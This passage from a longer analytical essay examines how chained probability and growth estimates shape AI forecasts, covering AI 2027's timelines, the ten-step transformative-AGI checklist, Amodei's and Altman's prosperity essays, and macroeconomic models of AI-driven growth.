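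The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which felt too high to them. Two estimates that relied mainly on surveys gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. An earlier survey of five current or former employees of AI companies had shown a similar gap. Asked directly how much faster progress would be with 30 copies of every colleague working at 30 times the speed, the respondents gave answers that averaged about 5, but their speed-ups for separate factors multiplied to about 14.

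Splitting a question into parts can therefore inflate the answer as easily as deflate it. Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a product close to zero, while multiplying many speed-ups, each a little above one, tends to give a very large overall speed-up. Someone who rejects a long list of obstacles as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy should be just as wary of a long list of factors that accelerate progress.

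Kokotajlo and Lifland discarded the 417, but the surveys they used instead were small. One was a poll of six AI safety researchers. In another, eight of the authors' friends, who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, estimated how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there. The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the four speed-ups, and halving them all would double the length of every step. In December 2025 the authors added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

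### The story and the claim behind it

The exact story of *AI 2027* is almost certainly false, even by its own estimates. *AI 2027* gives a 90% chance that the superhuman researcher will arrive by March 2028 if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Spread evenly over 13 months, that is about 7% a month, so the researcher is unlikely to arrive in exactly August 2027, the month given in the story. The other dates and all the political events would also have to be right, which makes the full story far less likely.

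None of this counts against the broader claim that superintelligence could follow soon after AI automates coding. Many scenarios, with different companies, dates and endings, would make that claim true, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario "one of many possible futures" and say they made it concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague.

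But the claim still needs its own probability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, says one supplement shows why it is plausible that superhuman coders will arrive by 2027, and another shows why it is plausible that superintelligence will take about a year more. Even if each step is plausible, the two together may not be. If "plausible" means 30% for the first and 50% for the second, both together have a 15% chance. That is high enough to take seriously, but many readers of a detailed story would probably estimate a higher chance.

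The year in AI 2027's title also causes confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and 43% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and the chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027 is 82%. The most likely date is a reasonable choice for a story, since a story needs one date for each event, but it is a poor summary of a forecast with a long tail on one side.

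The authors' dates have since moved. In December 2025 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the story had. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. A revision to one link in the chain thus accounted for much of a delay longer than the time between the story's publication and its superintelligence. (In 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier again.)

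### titotal's criticism

The takeoff supplement starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses a separate model to estimate when that coder will arrive. One of the model's methods extends a trend measured by the AI evaluation group METR, in which AI systems complete tasks that would take a person longer and longer. One version of this method assumes that task length grows faster than exponentially.

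titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this model in detail. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argued that the case for faster-than-exponential growth was conceptually flawed, that some of the graphs were unjustified, and that the projections ignored many important variables. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which lengthened his timelines a little, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

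Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.9 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 60 months. AI can then do tasks of any length within five years, whether it starts from tasks of one hour or one second. The date therefore depends largely on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and current ability hardly affects it.

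Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, and offered a $500 bounty in thanks. He did not accept that the criticisms overturned the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Others took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* reports having distrusted the faster-than-exponential curve too, and having set its probability to about zero when experimenting with the code, but still defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in several places.

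titotal and Lifland could both be right. A flaw in the model removes a reason to believe in superhuman coders by 2027, but it does not show that they won't arrive. If the authors' judgement is what really supports the conclusion, though, the curves add less than they appear to. titotal's main worry was that people were making life decisions on the strength of such models.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

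Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and put the cost at under $25 an hour. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it.

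| Step (by 2043) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| 2. We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. We invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. We massively scale up production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
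| 6. Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| 8. Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" admits that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". It also says that readers who substitute their own numbers will find it hard to get above 10%. Reaching 10% would take an average of about 79% per step, compared with the paper's average of about 58%.

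The deadline and the definition account for much of the result. The same paper gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders has said that AGI too expensive or too uneven to meet the contest's definition is much more likely by 2043. Such a system could still threaten human control, even if it couldn't affordably teach swimming, one of Sanders's examples of a job that is hard to automate. The 0.4% is therefore unsuitable as the first premise of an argument about doom.

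Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their method against the charge that it guarantees a low number. They say their steps are general enough to leave out no parallel route to transformative AGI, and that their probabilities are truly conditional. Commenters on the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* challenged both claims, and Sanders answered them at length.

### Is every step necessary?

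The contest's definition requires low running costs and capable robots, so an AI that writes superb software but cannot cook, or that costs $1,000 an hour, would not qualify. But the exact meaning of the 60% for robots is unclear because, as AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out, very capable AI could make do with existing robot bodies, while weaker AI would need far better ones.

Faster learning is a less convincing requirement. Sanders agreed that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but it would be one if AGI arrived in, say, 2038, with only four years left to train it for nearly every job. Massive growth in chip production is necessary only if AI needs a great deal of computing power. Sanders said the paper had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. If so, the step means "we have enough chips", which is a weaker condition than its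 label suggests.

Wars and pandemics raise a different problem. Sanders explained that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long. This makes the step necessary almost by definition. But Christiano objected that the 70% then only adjusts for one piece of bad news, and that a fair list would also adjust for good news.

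He also thought the whole structure was "unnecessarily conjunctive", because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the need for chips. He compared the argument to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above average, and answering as though all five had to be. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, their sum will be above average half the time, but all five will be above average only 3% of the time. Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. That doesn't meet the objection, because conditional probabilities would only give the correct chance of every step happening, when AGI may not need every step. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism when he saw that the paper allows for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, so the objection applies to some steps more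 than others.

The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other factor. It rests on an estimate that matching a human brain would take 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations per second. Christiano tested this estimate against self-driving cars. If driving uses about 1% of the brain, a self-driving car should need at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, but he thought existing ones used about 10¹⁴. Sanders replied that the paper's range of uncertainty was wide enough to include such a result, and that the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar places. He added that cutting the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. With the other steps unchanged, the total would still be below 1%. Even if running costs were certain to be cheap, the total would rise only to 2.5%, so critics who want a much higher answer have to dispute several steps or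 the structure of the argument.

### Did they condition fully?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made some effort to condition their estimates on the earlier steps succeeding. They expected chip factories and power stations to go up much faster in a world on track for transformative AGI, and Sanders said their stand-alone estimate for that step would have been far below 46%. They also thought such a world would face more regulation and greater risks of war and engineered pandemics.

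Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found places where the paper's probabilities did not seem fully conditioned on the earlier steps. Much of the war risk it describes involves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production has grown massively by then, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan should matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that he and his co-author might have anchored on today's distribution of production. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, similarly argued that depressions should be rarer and less disruptive in an economy that AI is already transforming.

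These corrections have a limited effect. The last five steps together have a probability of 38%, so removing all of them would raise the total probability from 0.4% to about 1.1%.

Ngo's other proposal makes much more difference. The checklist has five steps for events that could push the world off track, and none for events that could push it back on. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that supplies key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with money. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world on track when it otherwise would not be, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. The total then becomes

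0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = 14%

or more than 30 times the original figure. Even at 1% each, it comes to about 3%. Ngo acknowledged that catching up might be harder than falling behind, because a world that misses the deadline may miss it by decades. Sanders replied that they had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, that doing so led to much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable". This concession does serious damage to the claim that the checklist leaves out no parallel routes. The product may be a fair estimate for the route on the list, but it is too low as an estimate of the outcome.

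One commenter thought it premature to call the method a fallacy, since businesses routinely predict how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and this works better than guessing the final figure. Those businesses can usually measure what fraction of visitors passes each step, but nobody has comparable data on how often a civilisation with AGI algorithms goes on to invent cheap robots.

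### The story beside the checklist

The two arguments share some conditions, but these are much easier to miss in the story than in the checklist. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a version of the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, assumes no major catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. These assumptions are close to the last five steps of the checklist. If the risk in those steps were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of derailment would be about 9% in any two years, against 62% for the whole period, so leaving it out distorts a forecast for 2027 much less than one for 2043. But someone who reads only the story will not see that this risk has been left out, or that the forecast also assumes returns to research stay high enough for each milestone to speed up the next.

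Readers can replace any number in the checklist that they disagree with, as many commenters did. However, the numbered list can make one uncertainty look like several. Ngo saw better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots as aspects of a single trend. Suppose he is right, and that once the algorithms exist, each of the next four steps has a 90% chance. The first five steps then have a combined probability of 39%, compared with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 1%. With their figures for the last five steps unchanged, the total is about 15%.

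The two arguments differ mainly over how much AI speeds up its own development. When Christiano pressed him, Sanders said this was probably their biggest disagreement. He reasoned that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, the company would in effect have 800, which would help, but it would soon run short of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder alone to make research five times faster, and they think better AI researchers would get around the shortage by choosing better experiments. They therefore wrote a story in which AI completes in months steps that would take people decades, while Sanders kept the conditional probabilities in his checklist low even for steps after the algorithms exist.

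## Arguments from automation to prosperity

Ted Sanders and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI will be able to do nearly all human work. The best-known hopeful essays about AI begin at roughly that level of ability and describe how it leads to faster research, economic growth and better lives for most people. Economists have modeled the middle of this chain mathematically, and their estimates range from a barely measurable effect on growth to growth about ten times as fast as today's.

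### Five steps in two essays

Two of these essays are *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by Altman, the head of a rival AI company. Neither man numbers his premises, but both essays fit the same five steps.

| Step | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI arrives | Assumption: possibly as early as 2026, possibly much later | Assertion: the least likely part of the work is over |
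| 2. It speeds up research | Detailed argument: major discoveries in biology come at least 10 times as often | Short argument: scientists already say they are two or three times as productive |
| 3. The results spread through the real world | Argument for medicine, from the record of vaccines and other drugs | Conditional claim: progress speeds up if robots can build robots and data centres |
| 4. Economies grow much faster | "Dream scenario" of 20% a year in poor countries | Assertion: the world gets richer very quickly |
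| 5. Most people share in the gains | Argument for health; open question for incomes | Condition: people must spread access widely |

Neither Altman nor Amodei gives any step a probability, so neither multiplies probabilities along the chain. The closest figure to a probability, Amodei's "maybe 50%", is the share of AI's health benefits that he thinks could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Both arguments also depend on AI being safe. Altman lists this as a task, while Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right" and discusses the dangers in a later essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

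Amodei argues hardest for the second step. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half the progress in biology, and he thinks a shortage of talent holds such discoveries back. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

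Amodei's examples are all successes, which weakens the argument. Talented researchers have also studied Alzheimer's disease for decades without working out what causes it. He expects AI to supply better measuring tools that will solve that problem, but slow experiments could explain the lack of progress just as well. For the third step, he points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and that trials are usually slow because most new drugs barely work.

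He becomes less confident as the chain goes on. He is less sure of growth than of new inventions, because economies involve more human constraints than laboratories do, and he is less sure still of better government. In his dream scenario, growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. That range is a little generous. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, and with no population growth, income would reach about $12,400 after ten years, which is close to China's level, but only about $5,000 after five.

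Amodei opens his later sections by assuming that everything in the earlier ones has gone well, which is how the chain rule requires us to judge each step. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". If he means that it has less than a 50% chance, so does his full vision, however good the prospects for medicine.

Much of the benefit would remain even if one step in the chain failed. A cure for cancer is worth having even where democracy is declining, and a country that grows by 5% a year instead of 20% is still getting richer. A large improvement in people's lives may therefore be far more likely than the full vision. Alignment is the exception, because a failure there could eliminate all the other benefits.

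Altman gives fewer reasons. He says the least likely part is over, and it's true that a step that has already happened no longer lowers the probability of the whole chain. But alignment and wide access are still to come, and he doesn't show that they are more likely than the inventions behind ChatGPT were. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

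### Growth as a multiplication

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplies quantities rather than probabilities. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links cost savings on particular tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 20% cheaper, total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by about 1%.

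Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the calculation out as four factors and replace three of Acemoglu's inputs with their own.

| Factor, over ten years | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks on which AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
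| Labour's share of the value of exposed tasks | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| **Extra growth per year, in percentage points** | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Acemoglu's first two figures imply that AI will affect less than 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years. In the published version of his paper, he estimates a total gain of no more than 0.66%. He thinks even that may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

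Aghion and Bunel's total is almost ten times as large. The higher exposure multiplies the result by 3, the higher profitability by 2.2 and the larger saving by 1.5.

Their change to the second factor has the best support. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision and reflects what would be profitable to automate at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get any cheaper. The same study implies that the figure would rise to about 50% after ten years if the cost of computing keeps falling by 22% a year, and to about 80% if that cost halves every year.

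The change to the first factor is shakier. The 60% comes from research on the abilities that jobs require, while the 19.9% comes from a count of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that a share of tasks is about the same as a share of GDP. Definitions of exposure also vary widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework with different inputs, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

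The third factor depends on which experiments are averaged. Acemoglu's 27% is the midpoint between a 40% gain for writing tasks and a 14% gain for customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer-service staff because the staff's productivity kept rising after the first month. They also include a study that found a 56% gain for programmers. Acemoglu left that study out because the programmers' task was so narrow.

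Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to all four questions would get a gain of 6.25%, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure. As with the premises for doom, the result depends partly on how the calculation is set up. But researchers can measure how much time AI saves a customer-service agent and check which companies find it worth buying, so better data should narrow the range. They have no comparable way to measure the chance that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity.

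Correlation between the factors matters here too. Suppose AI would save 40% on half of the exposed tasks and 10% on the other half, an average of 25%. If companies use it only for the first half, the saving across all exposed tasks is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Multiplying 50% by the overall average gives 12.5%. The third factor therefore has to be the average saving on the tasks where companies use AI, just as each step in a chained argument needs a probability conditional on the earlier steps.

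Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies, which gives an estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Electricity raised the growth of European labour productivity from 1.8% to 3.1% a year in the 1920s, and computers raised America's from 1.4% to 2.2% around 2000, but both rates later fell below their starting levels. It is still unclear from the statistics who is right. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster found no strong evidence yet of a lasting acceleration. In *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues still left open whether the effect would be 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

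### When output feeds back into research

Both calculations leave out AI that speeds up research, although most of Amodei's and Altman's hopes depend on it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while omitting the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the omission and say it may make their own estimate a lower bound. They add that a few big companies already dominate the supply of data and computing power, and that weak competition could push growth below their estimate. The estimate is therefore a lower bound only if faster research adds more to growth than weak competition takes away.

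*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to the light bulb and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, while the microscope's effect lasted much longer because it helped scientists make further discoveries. If AI is more like the microscope, a calculation based on how much it lowers the cost of tasks will miss most of its effect.

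Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work through the most extreme version of the argument from automation to prosperity in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year. Their main argument is that if AI can do workers' jobs, a country can increase its supply of labour through investment. Today it can build more factories this way, but it can't manufacture more workers.

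Let β be the percentage by which output rises when the inputs that money can buy rise by 1%, and γ the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. In a standard growth model, growth keeps accelerating if

β + γ > 1

An estimate for the United States puts γ at about 0.32. Machines and buildings alone have a β of about 0.3, for a total of 0.62, which is too low for runaway growth. With AI workers, β could be close to 1 and the total about 1.3. Doubling all the inputs would then eventually multiply output by 2.5, leaving more to invest in the next round. A β of 0.7 would be enough to bring the total above 1, the threshold for runaway growth.

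Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument requires no new technology, only cheap AI workers. They assume that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ computer operations per second, so enough hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. Growth could then exceed 30% a year if people invested a fifth of their income, as many countries do. At 10¹⁶ operations, the hardware would cost ten times as much, and explosive growth would look unlikely at current prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in their ten-step checklist, put the same quantity at 10²⁰ to 10²¹. At 10²⁰, the hardware for one worker would cost $1.5 billion. The hopeful growth model and the sceptical checklist therefore differ by a factor of at least 100,000 on one input, and this difference matters far more than whether either of them multiplies probabilities.

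Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections to the case for explosive growth. They think five are unlikely to succeed: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, alignment problems and faulty statistics. They think the other four are very unlikely to succeed: research getting harder, a preference for human-made goods, physical limits, and whatever kept earlier inventions from speeding up growth. If "unlikely" means 15%, "very unlikely" means 5% and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.85⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 36%.

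They warn against this calculation because the objections share causes. If AI is clever enough to get around one bottleneck, it can probably get around others. They estimate that, given AI that can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not". They call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low and cite Tom Davidson's earlier estimate of 30%.

Elsewhere, the same paper puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth both happening this century at about even. Taken literally, the two statements are compatible only if automation is certain, but the wording may be loose. An 80% chance of automation and a 60% chance of explosive growth after it would give a 48% chance of both, and both statements would be roughly true.

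Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole loop in which investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these let AI do more tasks, output rises, and part of that output pays for more AI. The model includes some constraints that slow growth, such as the cost of expanding factories quickly and limits on energy, but leaves out others, such as shortages of data. Users choose the assumptions, and the model calculates what follows from them. Like the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, it does not estimate how likely the assumptions are to be true.

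### The tasks AI can't do

The main counterargument is that the tasks AI does worst will limit everything else. Even if AI could design a drug in an afternoon, patients would still wait five years for it if the trial took that long. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the sectors where productivity hardly improves take up more and more of the economy and hold back its growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the size of the problem. Suppose AI does most tasks in unlimited quantities and people still have to do a fraction *f*. A number ρ, which is negative here, describes how badly the economy copes with having plenty of some tasks and little of others. The further it is below zero, the worse the bottleneck. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

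*f*^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

If they stop working, it rises only by *f*^(1/ρ).

| Severity of the bottleneck | 25% of tasks left: workers move | 25% left: workers stop | 10% left: workers move | 10% left: workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (ρ = −0.4) | 128 times | 32 times | 3,200 times | 320 times |
| Moderate (ρ = −1) | 16 times | 4 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| Severe (ρ = −2) | 8 times | 2 times | 32 times | 3 times |
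| Total (no substitution at all) | 4 times | no change | 10 times | no change |

Bottlenecks therefore reduce the gains enormously, but the remaining gains can still be large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the severe case pessimistic, since studies of how easily American companies replace workers with machines imply values of ρ between about −0.1 and −1.2. But those studies cover broad categories, and particular tasks, such as anaesthesia, can be much harder to replace.

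The speed of growth also matters. An eightfold rise in output counts as explosive growth if it takes less than eight years. Over 30 years, the same rise is about 7% growth a year, roughly the rate that fast-growing poor countries have reached in the past.

The formula also helps explain how Acemoglu's small estimate and forecasts of explosive growth could both be right, at different times. In the moderate case, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Most of the gain comes at the end, when AI removes the last bottlenecks. If AI took over only Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, output would rise by about 10% even if AI did them at no cost. He and those who expect explosive growth mostly disagree about how much work AI will do and how soon.

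Alignment affects this chain even if no catastrophe occurs. If people can't trust AI to work unsupervised, supervision becomes one of the tasks that only people can do. Erdil and Besiroglu think this need for supervision could plausibly prevent explosive growth if it left a quarter of all tasks to people and those tasks were a severe bottleneck.

### From output to incomes

Even very fast growth would not make most people better off unless they got some of the proceeds. Their share could come as wages, as income from things they own, or through the government.

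Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while workers' share falls from 60% to 15%. Workers' income drops from 60 to 45, and owners' income rises from 40 to 255. A 6% tax on the owners' 255 would make up the workers' loss. This supports Altman's point that a much richer world could afford policies that people can't seriously consider now. The example does not show that governments would collect the tax, or that the owners, who would have far more money than before, would allow it.

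Amodei's argument about wages relies at first on comparative advantage. If AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and get paid well for it, because AI's share of the work is worth little without theirs. The remaining human tasks are the bottlenecks that hold back growth, but they also keep wages up. The closer AI comes to doing everything, the faster output can grow and the less anyone needs to pay people, so the fourth and fifth steps of the prosperity chain are negatively correlated to some degree. Multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities would overstate the chance of getting both through the labour market.

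Amodei accepts that comparative advantage will stop protecting people once AI is cheap and good enough at everything. He suggests that a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people, might be part of the answer, but says that exploitative outcomes are also possible. He argues at length that biology should speed up but says he has no clear answers to this economic question, so the step that matters most to the claim of prosperity has the least support.

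The early evidence on wages is encouraging, but it covers only people who still have their jobs. *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later article by Aghion, Bunel and a colleague, cites a study in which the less productive workers gained most from AI at first, which reduced inequality within companies.

Cheap and widely available superintelligence, which Altman hopes for, wouldn't guarantee that everyone shares in the prosperity either. A person with no wages and no property could have a brilliant AI adviser and still be unable to pay the rent. The problem is harder for poor countries, because they have few AI companies and therefore few owners of those companies to tax.

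The growth models are little help with this step. *GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers all find other tasks or that they never work again, and this choice changes total output. But the model has a single representative household, which receives everything the economy produces, so it can't show who would be left out or go hungry.

### An economic crisis built from the same steps

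In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a story in which the failure of this last step destroys the growth as well. As Brady (2026) reports in the magazine Fortune, the authors of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* were Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028, by which time, Fortune (2026) says, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. The newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, summarises the chain:

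1. Companies replace office workers with AI agents.
2. Those workers stop spending.
3. Businesses that sell to consumers decline.
4. Borrowers default on private loans, and the losses spread to insurance companies.
5. The stock market collapses.

Van Geelen and Shah describe the process as a spiral with no natural brake. They don't assign probabilities to the steps, and they call the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in a preface reproduced in OODA Loop's brief of the same title. Investors reacted anyway, and according to Linas, IBM's shares fell by nearly 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip might have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

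The optimists also expect the first step. Whether a crisis follows depends on what happens to the money that companies no longer pay in wages. Suppose workers would have spent $90 of every $100 in lost wages. If the companies and their owners spend or invest only $60 of that $100, demand falls by $30. If they put all of it into new data centres, demand need not fall at all. Lower prices, new jobs, interest-rate cuts and government spending could also make up for some of the loss.

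Linas objects that all of these forces would have to fail at the same time, and that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight that, according to Fortune, used current economic data to argue against the scenario. Such data can show that the spiral had not begun in early 2026, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could begin by 2028. The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the panic over a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. His comparison is about how the audience reacted, and investors can overreact to a story whether or not it describes a real danger.

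The objection about speed is the strongest of these. The objection that every force would have to fail at once treats the failures as independent, a weakness it shares with other long multiplications. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI displaces workers very fast, in which case each of four forces has a 90% chance of failing, and an 80% chance that it displaces them slowly, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each force then has a 34% chance of failing overall, and multiplying four of those gives 1.3%. The correct answer is 13%, almost all of it from the fast case, where new jobs, lower prices and government help all arrive too late for the same reason. These numbers are invented, and the scenario may well deserve a far lower probability, but counting the forces is not enough to show that.

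### Who multiplies

Writers have assigned probabilities to the steps of arguments for doom far more often than to those of arguments for prosperity. Carlsmith, Soares, and Cappelen and colleagues all put probabilities on the parts of their arguments, while Amodei and Altman give none. The economists also multiply factors together, but Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel do so to estimate the size of a gain rather than its probability, and the explosive-growth estimates stop at total output, before the step where people get paid. Growiec and Prettner are an exception, since they assign probabilities to both a good outcome and doom in their tree.

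Part of the difference comes from the writers' aims. Carlsmith wanted to know how worried to be. Amodei says he wants to give people something to fight for, and a goal can be worth pursuing at almost any odds. But he also makes forecasts, such as a century of medical progress within ten years, and anyone who uses the essay as a reason to build AI faster also treats it as a forecast.

Critics can dispute Carlsmith's numbers one by one, but to do the same with the prosperity essays, they first have to supply the steps and the numbers. The earlier example of a prosperity chain, with five steps at 80% each, gave prosperity a 33% chance. Most of the remaining 67% would fall between prosperity and doom, including AI that disappoints, growth like that in Aghion and Bunel's estimate, and a rich world in which most of the money goes to a few people. Someone who reads that doom has a 5% chance and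 sees no figure for prosperity can easily mistake the other 95% for the chance of prosperity, when much of it belongs to these intermediate outcomes.

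## What probability theory says about multiplying steps

People who think Carlsmith's 5% is too low often blame the multiplication, and their favourite example is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

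### Silver's six coin tosses

The online entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver had originally given him a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied about 74%.

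That gap is evidence against Silver's last two figures, and much weaker evidence against the 2%. If each of the first four stages had a 50% chance and the last two had a combined chance of 74%, the right forecast in August 2015 was 0.5⁴ × 74%, or 4.6%. This is about three times Silver's product, but Trump would still have been unlikely to win. The 74% also reflected facts that nobody could have known in August, such as the size of Trump's victories. Someone who learned only that he had got through four stages might reasonably have put his chance of getting through the last two between 25% and 74%.

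Silver revised his forecast faster than his stages implied. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver was giving Trump 12 or 13% by early January, before anyone had voted. Even if Trump had cleared two stages by then, four remaining stages at 50% each would have given him only 6%. Silver later wrote that he had "acted like a pundit", and suggested that he should have started from 10 to 12%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that Silver had not built a real statistical model, and added that the data had clearly pointed to Trump for a long time. If so, Silver's main mistake was to use round numbers instead of polls, and he would have been just as wrong if he had guessed 2% without listing any stages.

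### Charges and replies

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky raises three objections to this way of forecasting. One is that when people estimate the probability of a later step, they do not fully account for the earlier steps having happened. Silver probably pictured Trump in the spring of 2016 as the weak candidate he had seen the summer before, instead of one who had already come through four stages. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing to account for the earlier steps is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience it.

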